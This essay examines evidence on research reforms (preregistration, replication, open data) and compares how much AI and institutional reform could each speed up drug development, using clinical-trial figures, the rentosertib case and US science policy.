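Sharing data and code lets other people check an analysis or reuse the data, and open access lets anyone read the paper for free. Routine replication means repeating studies as standard practice, ideally before anyone builds on them.

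### Fewer successful studies

The most striking evidence on registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the NIH's heart and lung institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

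Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported about half of the 25 as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Around 2000, ordinary heart care also improved, so new treatments had less room to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. The earlier trials more often measured intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. That difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

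Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have shown that registration caused the fall. The 8% success rate after registration also looks unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* later examined 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably accounts for a good part of the fall in the heart trials, but a fall from 57% to 8% is too large to expect elsewhere.

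*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found a similar gap in psychology when it compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The higher figure is hard to believe, because studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only about 80% of hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true.

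Part of the gap may arise because people often use registered reports to repeat earlier work that somebody already doubted. Scheel cautions in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the gap may be smaller for original research and that the two samples came from different searches.

Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish seems to do less. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, the shares of positive results were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116. Disappointing results may still have gone unpublished, or researchers may have written vague plans and departed from them. In either case, a preregistration badge is weak evidence that a study's result is true.

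### How many findings hold up

Replication projects estimate how much there is to fix. Brian Nosek's psychology project repeated 100 studies and matched the original result 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments were successfully replicated.

The largest project so far, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and reported its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 54 journals, published between 2009 and 2018. The replications were usually large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size, but they found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the effects explained about 1% of the variation in what was measured,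 instead of 6%.

The claim that half of findings replicate depends on how success is defined. The researchers applied 13 definitions, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original result with the new one, which counts the original's success toward the outcome. The lowest came from counting a replication as successful only if the original estimate fell within the new study's margin of error. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original false, since the second team may have made a mistake or studied people who differed in a relevant way.

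Biomedical research may do no better. In 2018 a group of Brazilian laboratories set out to repeat 60 to 100 experiments from their own country, each in at least three laboratories. They reported in 2025, four years later than planned, with usable results for 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of those had replicated, depending on how replication was defined.

SCORE gives reformers little evidence of improvement so far. Success rates did not change significantly with publication year, although the replication crisis began in the middle of the period. This is a weak test, because few of the papers used the new methods and the sample stops in 2018. A sample from the 2020s would be much more informative.

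### Sharing data, code and papers

In a second SCORE study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues tested whether somebody else could get the same numbers by running the same analysis on the same data. They looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained them from the researchers in only 24% of cases. They exactly reproduced 75% of papers when they had both data and code, 43% when they had data alone, and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

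Journal rules that require authors to share their data appear to work. Data were available for 87.5% of papers in journals with such a rule, compared with 16% in journals without one. The share of the journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. However, economics and political science adopted the rules earliest and may already have been more careful. Western University of Health Sciences' *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026) likewise notes that the causal link still needs testing.

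Getting the same numbers is a weak test, since a badly designed study can pass it. Reuse is a better argument that open data speeds up discovery. For decades, biologists have deposited the protein structures they work out in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, partly because journals required it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on that archive, so one of AI's most celebrated scientific results depended on a data-sharing rule as well as on the AI itself.

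The evidence on open access is mixed. Philip Davis randomly made some articles in 36 journals free to read. Those articles were downloaded more but not cited more over three years, presumably because most people who write papers already had access through a university. Companies often lack that access, and Kevin Bryan and Yasin Ozcan found that after the NIH required the papers it funded to be free, patents cited them 12–27% more often, while citations from other academics didn't change. A patent can cite a paper that didn't lead to the invention, but this is among the few results for any of these reforms that bear on the speed of progress.

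### A retracted success story

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, November 2023) seemed to give reformers the proof they needed. Over six years, four laboratories made 16 new discoveries and then repeated one another's work, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. Of the replications, 86% succeeded. The effects were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's own confirmatory test, compared with about half as large in earlier projects. The team concluded that rigorous methods explained the results.

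The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes these methods, announced the paper in a post called *The reforms are working*. Nosek, the center's executive director, co-wrote the paper.

Within two weeks, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had objected that the project couldn't support its main claim (*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*, 2023). All four laboratories used the rigorous methods, so there was no comparison group. The laboratories also used pilot studies to choose which effects to test further, and dropping weak effects at that stage could have raised the success rate by itself.

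*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, also showed that the project had registered a different question, whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink, which is an idea close to the paranormal. The data didn't support that idea, and the project's researchers moved most of those results to the supplement. They then built the article around replicability, using analyses they had not preregistered, while stating that they had.

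*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cited "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses and predictions", among other faults. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for that investigation. Hullman couldn't tell which set of effects "original discoveries" referred to from one passage to the next, and found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots. The journal shares the blame, because reviewers had pointed out the missing information about the pilots before publication. The authors contested some of the objections and planned a new submission.

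One commenter on Hullman's post said that an enormous number of papers would fail if journals treated every unjustified causal claim and missing preregistration this way. That may be true, but this paper was about the value of avoiding those faults. *Should meta-scientists hold themselves to higher standards?* takes the sensible view that metascience is just science and the same standards should apply to both.

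The retraction removed the best-known direct evidence that the whole package of reforms works, though it doesn't show that rigorous methods fail. Open practice helped to expose the problem, because critics could compare the article with the project's public files. Nobody has replaced that evidence with a trial that assigns some laboratories to the new methods and others to their usual ones. Anyone reading a strong claim about a reform can ask what the comparison group was. If the registration is public, they can also check in ten minutes whether the researchers chose their measure of success before they saw the data.

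### What critics object to

The most practical complaint is that writing plans, cleaning data and documenting code takes time, and American project leaders already spend 44% of their research time on administration. Some fears look exaggerated, since in the matched psychology studies journals took an average of 258 days to review the preregistered papers and 269 to review the others. But those figures exclude the researchers' own hours, which hardly anyone has measured. Miske and colleagues add that a very burdensome sharing rule could lead people to post files that nobody else can use.

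The reforms also fit many kinds of research badly. A historian can't preregister what an archive will contain, and a theorist may have no data. Researchers may be unable to publish interviews with patients safely. SCORE left out qualitative research, so its replication rates don't apply to it. The political scientist Kevin Munger accuses Daniël Lakens, a prominent reformer, of wanting to impose rules on all of social science without showing that they improve it. This objection is more pressing now that governments are involved, as with the US order on "gold standard science".

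Reformers reply that a plan allows exploration as long as researchers label it. For sensitive data, they recommend secure data centres or artificial datasets that preserve the statistical results without describing real people. These are good answers to the claim that the reforms are impossible outside experiments, but they don't provide the evidence Munger demands that the reforms help there.

A deeper criticism is that replication rates are the wrong target. Devezer and colleagues dispute the common view that reproducibility is the cornerstone of science. A result can replicate perfectly and still be false, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high gives the same wrong answer every time. The title of one reply, *The torture of straw men*, suggests that few reformers hold so crude a view. The SCORE researchers write that the problem "is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence",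 and concede that nobody knows the best replication rate.

The best replication rate is unlikely to be 100%. Suppose a field tests 1,000 bold ideas, of which 100 are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of detecting one that isn't there. The field will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of its positive findings will be false even if every researcher behaves perfectly. If half of the ideas were true, only 6% of positive findings would be false. A field can therefore improve its replication rate by testing safer ideas, whereas funding reformers want it to test riskier ones.

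### What fewer false leads are worth

Registration may have been very valuable for heart research even though far fewer trials succeeded afterward, because doctors stop giving people treatments that don't work. One of the later trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a common hormone combination increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it. This large benefit to patients came from abandoning a treatment, and the estimate doesn't measure how much sooner anyone found a better one.

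Reliability speeds up discovery when it saves scientists from following up false leads. Suppose a field publishes 100 leads and half are false, which is roughly what SCORE would suggest if every failed replication meant a false finding. Reform then removes 25 of the false leads and none of the true ones, leaving 75 leads, a third of them false. Scientists who follow up every lead still find the same 50 true ones, but with a quarter less follow-up work.

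The saving in total effort depends on how much research follows up other people's findings. There seems to be no good measurement of that share, so the table shows three possible values. The last column covers the case where the reforms add 5% to the effort of producing leads, because of larger samples and extra paperwork.

| Share of effort spent on follow-up | Total effort saved | Research multiplier | Multiplier if leads cost 5% more |
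|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 7.5% | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.14 | 1.11 |

If scientists spend 30% of their effort on follow-up, the benefit disappears once producing leads takes about 11% more effort. That could easily happen in a field where researchers have to double their samples. Even if scientists did nothing but follow-up, the multiplier would be only 1.33.

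The example assumes that a false lead takes as much work as a true one. If scientists usually spot a false lead halfway through, the saving in follow-up work drops from 25% to about 17%. If they spend three times as long on a false lead as on a true one, trying to rescue an idea their careers depend on, the saving rises to 37.5%. Medicine probably has more of these lengthy false leads than psychology does, since a company can spend years developing a drug based on a mistaken laboratory result.

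It also matters that reform removed only false leads. Suppose stricter standards removed 30 false leads and 10 true ones. A third of the remaining 60 would still be false, so the replication rate would be just as high, but the field would make 40 discoveries instead of 50. If follow-up takes 30% of effort, total effort would fall by only 12%, so research productivity would drop by about 9% even though the replication rate had improved.

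Routine replication could catch false leads after publication without discouraging bold ideas. If half of all leads are false and a replication always gives the right answer, checking each lead first pays off when the check costs less than half as much as the full follow-up. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, the Brazilian project won a grant of about $275,000. That is roughly $2,800 to $4,600 per planned experiment. Each usable result cost more than that, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a drug. For an inexpensive psychology survey, the check might cost as much as the follow-up. It therefore makes sense to replicate the findings that people are about to spend a lot of money on and leave most of the others alone.

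The benefits of replication and registration also overlap. Once registration has cut the share of false leads to a third, replicating a lead before following it up is worthwhile only if the replication costs less than a third as much as the follow-up. Adding the two reforms' separate benefits would therefore overstate their combined benefit.

A fair range for the research multiplier from better research practice is about 1 to 1.15, with 1.05 as a reasonable single guess. This is smaller than the range for funding reform, even though there is stronger evidence that these reforms change what researchers report. The range leaves out the value of sparing patients bad treatments and the value of the occasional shared dataset that matters as much as the Protein Data Bank. Such a dataset could be worth more than everything else in this area combined, but nobody can predict which one it will be.

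## Testing the claim on medicine

False leads are especially expensive in drug development. Following one drug from idea to patient shows which delays AI could remove and which ones reform could.

### From an idea to a patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is good enough to be a candidate drug. Researchers test the candidate in the laboratory and in animals to see whether it is likely to harm people. They then give it to a few dozen people in a Phase 1 trial to find a safe dose, look for signs that it works in a Phase 2 trial, and compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients in a Phase 3 trial. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then review the results.

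In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for each stage of drug development at large companies. The costs are in 2008 dollars and include spending on candidates that failed. The last column is a judgement about what could shorten each stage.

| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Cost per approved drug | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
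| Designing a candidate | 4.5 | 51% | $219m | Mostly AI |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 69% | $62m | AI, if regulators accept its predictions |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | $128m | Mostly reform |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | $185m | Reform, and AI to some extent |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | $235m | Reform, and AI to some extent |
| Review | 1.5 | 91% | $44m | Mostly reform |

The whole process of developing a drug takes 13.5 years and costs $873 million, or about $1.8 billion once the cost of tying up money for so long is included. About 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. Trials have since become more expensive. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, says they take roughly seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug.

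Neither AI nor reform can shorten the time a drug takes to act or a disease takes to progress. That wait may be a few days for an infection and many years for a treatment meant to prevent dementia. It falls mostly in Phases 2 and 3 of clinical trials, which also involve avoidable delays, such as those in finding hospitals, signing contracts and recruiting patients.

Designing the candidate takes a third of the total time. Even if AI did this instantly, drugs would arrive only 1.5 times as fast, by the speed-up formula used earlier for research.

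### The case that intelligence is not the main limit

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has run clinical trials, now works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that AI excels where the rules are complete or data are plentiful, and that biology has neither. She also notes that survival has improved little for some cancers. When her father fell ill with oesophageal cancer, about 20% of patients survived for five years, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9%.

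Some of her evidence is weak. She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, with little effect on cancer deaths. The 73-day figure was a 2011 projection. And American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke.

Her argument about money is better. The US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, which she calculates is 1.3% of what private investors will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. Investors expect a return and will use most of the computing power for other things, so the money isn't simply available for cancer research. But doubling public funding would be cheap by comparison. The first step in her roadmap, set out in *AI vs Cancer*, is to scale up AI tools that already work, so her position is close to the middle version of the rival claim.

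Ruxandra Teslo's best evidence in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* comes from osteoporosis, where researchers can already predict which drugs will work nearly as reliably as people hope AI will. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and respond similarly to drugs. Teslo reports that phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

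She blames the size of the trials. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Testing in rats made the drugs more likely to succeed but didn't shorten the trials. Cheap generic treatments for osteoporosis probably discourage investment too, so trial costs may not be the whole explanation.

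Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. Regulators accepted early signs of benefit in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Some of that money may come from research on other diseases, in which case total investment would rise by less.

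In other cases the science is finished but the treatment still doesn't spread. In 2025 doctors saved a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Teslo reports that the scientists involved can't easily repeat it for the next child because manufacturing is expensive, partly due to regulation. The company Adaptimmune brought two therapies for rare cancers to market but was still struggling to survive because they had cost so much to develop.

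The August article in Transformer puts more weight on missing data. Cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and it has no data archive comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold. Measuring everything inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells change as they become resistant to a drug. Old laboratory records often leave out important variables, and AI can't recover measurements that nobody made, however intelligent it is.

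AI developers seem to accept this point in their funding decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity linked to OpenAI, is paying for new Alzheimer's datasets and biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as a protein in the blood). One of its partners is EvE Bio, a focused research organisation, so the charity is funding a metascience reform to get the data that AI needs.

### How much faster could the laboratory work go?

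The most detailed estimate for biomedical research comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They collected 20 speed-ups from 16 publications and found two clusters. Most were either below threefold or very large, above tenfold for physical work and fiftyfold for thinking. They took a factor of two as realistic for current AI. For a highly advanced future system they assumed factors of 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work. They then applied a simple formula:

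total time = compressible time / speed-up + fixed time

The fixed time is the time the biology takes. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments, and three of the experiment months are fixed. Current AI would shorten the project to 19.5 months, making it 1.8 times as fast. The future system would shorten it to 3.6 months, including the three fixed months, making it ten times as fast.

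The tenfold result depends heavily on the assumption that only three of the 12 experimental months are fixed. If nine were fixed, the same future system would take 9.4 months, and the speedup would be only 3.8-fold. The factors of 100 and 25 come from favourable demonstrations. In one, an AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours.

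Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, averaging 72 months. Seven of the eight thought the future speed-ups were too high for running experiments and for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought the speed-up there was too high as well. The researchers found large gains more plausible in preparing manuscripts, publishing and getting ethics approval. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people is a very small sample, and experts tend to imagine new tools in the projects they already know.

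Some of the speedup that the study attributes to AI would come from reform. The study counts publishing as thinking that AI can make 100 times faster. But one of its sources found that peer review took 17 weeks, while another put a reviewer's work at about six hours per round. Almost all of the delay is waiting, which would disappear only if journals changed how they review papers. The study also covers research only up to publication, so it leaves out clinical trials.

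### The reply from AI developers

Better drug candidates would fail less often in trials. Paul and colleagues estimate that 34% of the drugs that enter Phase 2 pass it. If AI doubled that rate, about 23 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach patients, instead of 12. That would roughly double the number of new drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

There is little evidence yet that AI is better at finding drugs that work. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for drugs discovered with AI and found that 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1, which is much better than usual. Four of ten had passed Phase 2, which is about the normal rate. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people tolerate, but ten drugs are too few to show whether those molecules are also more likely to work. Newer systems may do better.

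AI might also make failed drugs useful by identifying the patients they help. More than 95% of new dementia treatments have failed, despite $43 billion of research spending, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines*. Researchers there applied an AI model to data from a trial in which an Alzheimer's drug had failed overall. Among patients predicted to decline slowly, the drug had slowed cognitive decline by 46%. But this is a subgroup result found after the trial ended, so it needs a new trial to confirm it.

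The recovery in drug approvals since about 2007 gives both sides some support. Teslo attributes it partly to better prediction, for instance from human genetics. But companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often demand less evidence.

Amodei and Teslo disagree most directly about how long trials must last. In an interview, Amodei speculated that trials of well-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo answers that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company still has to recruit patients and wait for results, however confident it is in the drug.

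She is right about the chance of success, but Amodei is also right that drugs with larger effects allow smaller trials. Statisticians often plan a trial around the number of events, such as fractures or deaths, that it needs to observe. With two equal groups, the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number is roughly

events needed = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 247 events, and one that prevents 60% needs only 37. Suppose 10,000 people join a trial and 1.5% of those on placebo break a bone each year. The weaker drug would need nearly two years of follow-up and the stronger one about four months.

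So a one-year trial is possible for a very effective drug if it acts quickly and the event is common. Safety sets a separate limit. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, researchers can be fairly sure only that the harm affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Showing this takes just as many people when the drug works better. For long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for at least 100 people to have taken the drug for a full year.

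Better surrogate endpoints could save more time than anything else on the developers' list. These are early measurements, such as bone density, that predict outcomes patients care about, such as fractures. Amodei expects AI to find and test more of them, especially for ageing and brain diseases. That could shorten a five-year trial to one year.

But a surrogate can predict an outcome without causing it, so changing the surrogate may not help the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats kill. When researchers tested two of the drugs against placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

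Researchers therefore have to check a surrogate against real outcomes in many trials. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to win regulators' acceptance of bone density for osteoporosis trials. The main obstacles were data scattered across companies, a lack of funding for something that would benefit every company, and a slow and unclear approval process. AI could analyse pooled data quickly, but someone has to persuade the companies to pool it. Transformer notes that the data for training AI to find better endpoints must come from trials that use the current ones.

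Finally, Amodei argues that if effective drugs became abundant, regulators would need to ask different questions. Their rules are based on the assumption that most candidates fail and many are unsafe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, or to accept records of earlier patients in place of part of a trial's placebo group. Teslo, by contrast, mostly wants more early trials, because they produce the human data that AI lacks.

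*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre, takes a sensible position between them. Regulators can test whether a model is reliable enough for a particular decision, even though its predictions aren't evidence that a drug helps patients. For example, if a model had correctly predicted liver damage for a thousand earlier drugs, it would make sense to let it replace some animal tests. The FDA has begun issuing guidance along these lines, and the centre wants it to move much faster.

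### Arguing both sides

Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research, has argued both sides of the question. In 2025 he published two essays, *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. He set out both views that year in an episode of the podcast *Hard Drugs*, in which he and Dattani followed a drug's path from discovery to delivery.

Optimists think that much about the body is knowable, and that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could identify the few most informative experiments, which people could run within a few years. Pessimists think the main obstacles are side effects, expensive trials, manufacturing and health systems. Trefethen thinks the pessimistic view is more common among people who have developed drugs.

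One of their examples seems to favour the optimists. In the 1990s researchers found that xanomeline, a possible Alzheimer's drug, reduced patients' hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they stopped developing it. Other scientists later combined it with trospium, a drug that blocks its effects in the gut but doesn't reach the brain. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. An AI system that had read the whole literature might have suggested the pairing years earlier. Trefethen has high hopes that AI will find new uses for old drugs.

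His co-host, Saloni Dattani, counters by quoting the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls that papers from 2003 to 2009 gave the impression that one protein design problem after another had been solved. Researchers are still working on all of them. Trefethen thinks AI will have a harder time speeding up work on safety than on effectiveness, because rare harms appear only in large groups and drug companies keep much of the relevant data private.

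Neither of them expects AI to cure all disease within a decade, although Trefethen thinks he is more hopeful than most scientists. They also point out that people can already solve some problems that come after approval. Egypt cut hepatitis C from over 10% of the population to near zero in a few years by screening people and treating them with existing drugs.

### Where AI-designed drugs stand

The most advanced test of the optimistic view is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the company reached a drug candidate in 18 months, compared with at least five to six years by the usual route.

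The Phase 2 trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China for 12 weeks, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring.

This result is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, did well in a Phase 2 trial of about 100 patients and then failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

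In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial that will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks (PharmaShots, *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*). The first patient received a dose on September 9. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021, so getting from candidate to approval would take about nine years. Adding the 18 months of design gives a total of 10 or 11 years. With conventional design the same drug would have taken 14 or 15, so AI has made the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. A single drug from a small company may not be typical, but the saving is close to what we would expect from the stage-by-stage figures.

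### What faster trials have achieved

The best example of a faster trial is RECOVERY, which tested treatments for COVID-19 in British hospitals. The first patient joined in March 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the plan, while a typical British trial a few years later took about 250 days to set up. By mid-June 2020, the researchers had compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with 4,321 who received ordinary care. The drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

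The trial was simple enough for busy doctors to run. They filled in short forms, a website assigned treatments at random, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. American hospitals faced the same disease and had at least as much scientific talent, but much of the research there and elsewhere was fragmented. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA examined nearly 2,900 groups of patients in COVID-19 treatment trials and found that only about 5% were in randomised trials large enough to give a useful answer. This is some of the best evidence that organisation can matter more than intelligence.

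RECOVERY also had unusual advantages. Hospitals were full of people with the same illness, and most deaths occurred within weeks. Britain has a national health service, and officials put the trial ahead of other research. Dexamethasone had been in use for decades, so its main risks were known. A trial of a new Alzheimer's drug would have only one of these advantages, the health service.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. The government spent more than $10 billion, partly to pay for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

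The programme built on years of research into related viruses. Infections were common enough for cases to accumulate quickly. The vaccines prevented about 95% of cases. Pfizer had a purchase agreement with the programme but paid for its own research. It had strong evidence of effectiveness by November 9, but it had to wait for the two months of safety data that the FDA required before applying for authorisation on November 20.

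Overlapping Phase 2 and Phase 3 would be expensive for ordinary drugs because most of them fail. Paul and colleagues estimate that each approved drug requires about 4.6 Phase 2 trials but only 1.6 Phase 3 trials. If companies started both phases together, they would run three extra Phase 3 trials per approved drug, at $150 million each. That would raise the cost of a drug by about half, or $460 million. If AI doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, the extra cost would fall to about $110 million. AI and this reform are therefore complements, because better candidates would make overlapping the phases affordable.

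Australia's reform is less dramatic but easier to copy. Most early trials there need approval only from an ethics committee. The company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, an ethics board and the FDA both review the plan. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, but this is a rough estimate from informal interviews with industry leaders. Australia also refunds part of small companies' research costs, which would attract trials even without faster approval. The system speeds up only early trials, and most of the spending and waiting come later.

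Teslo's other example is China, whose biotech companies account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from zero a decade ago. She credits faster trials for much of this growth. But China also trained many more scientists and invested heavily in biotechnology over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much faster trials contributed.

### One drug under four conditions

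The table combines this evidence for a drug whose benefit appears within about a year. The first column gives Paul and colleagues' figures, and the others are estimates.

| Years spent on | Neither | AI only | Reform only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a candidate | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
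| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **9.75** | **10.25** | **5.75** |

With AI only, design takes as long as it did for rentosertib. Larger effects and better matching of patients shorten the later trials a little, but the rules stay the same. With reform only, Phase 1 takes half as long, as in Australia, and faster set-up and recruitment save nine months in each later phase. With both, regulators also accept some AI predictions and early endpoints, which wouldn't happen with either change alone. The drug arrives 1.4 times as fast with AI, 1.3 times as fast with reform and 2.3 times as fast with both.

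A tenfold speedup would mean going from idea to patient in 16 months. The COVID-19 vaccines took less time, but they benefited from extensive earlier research, billions in public money and an epidemic that quickly produced cases for the trials.

Reform does better in this comparison when existing AI is counted with it. Insilico designed rentosertib with the tools of 2019 to 2021, so an 18-month design stage doesn't require frontier AI. Including that design stage in the reform-only column cuts the total to 7.25 years, 1.9 times as fast as today. Frontier AI without reform would reach only 1.6 times even if it designed the drug instantly and saved as much time in trials as the table assumes. In the earlier notation, *r* is 1.9 and *b* is 2.3, so reform and existing AI deliver about two-thirds of the available gain in speed. On this measure, the middle version of the rival claim holds for medicine.

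The result is less favourable for slow diseases. If a drug's benefit takes five years to appear, Phase 3 takes at least five years, and the total rises to at least 9.5 years even with both changes. Only a trustworthy early endpoint would reduce the total, and establishing one requires both pooled data and AI to analyse it.

Shorter trials also let researchers learn faster. Phases 1 and 2 together take four years today and would take two with both changes, with most of the reduction coming from reform. A decade would then allow five rounds of testing an idea in patients and improving it, instead of two and a half. That is closer to the "few tries" Amodei imagined.

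But a faster pipeline delivers each drug sooner and doesn't necessarily produce more drugs. Reform could increase the number by attracting investment. In the table, it shortens the pipeline by 3.25 years, and if the estimates from cancer research held over that whole period, investment would rise by 25% to 96%. Frontier AI could increase the number more directly by making Phase 2 trials succeed more often. Doubling the pass rate would double the number of new drugs, which could outweigh everything reform adds. AI had not yet shown that it could do this by 2024, when it had four successes in ten trials.

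## Judging how fast institutions can change

Faster trials and better grants help only if institutions adopt them. The United States in 2025 and 2026 is a good test, because reformers have rarely had so much official support. So far that support has produced many plans and a few real changes, but the government has also tried to cut the budgets of the agencies that would carry out the reforms.

### Plans and changes in Washington

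In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside clinical medicine, set out the order's nine principles in *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2025). For example, research should be reproducible, and scientists should value negative results. Psychology's reformers had asked for much the same, but many researchers distrust the order. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mary Feeney, a former NSF programme director, who worries about a "political agenda hidden behind the words".

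In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set out a broader plan in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). He argued that scientific productivity had slowed and that researchers had good reason to choose safe projects. Some grants, he wrote, now take nearly two years from application to award. He wants grants to be awarded faster and to last longer, and he wants more kinds of research institution and a metascience unit in federal science agencies. He also expects institutions built for the last century to slow even the most capable AI, which is close to the weak version of the rival claim.

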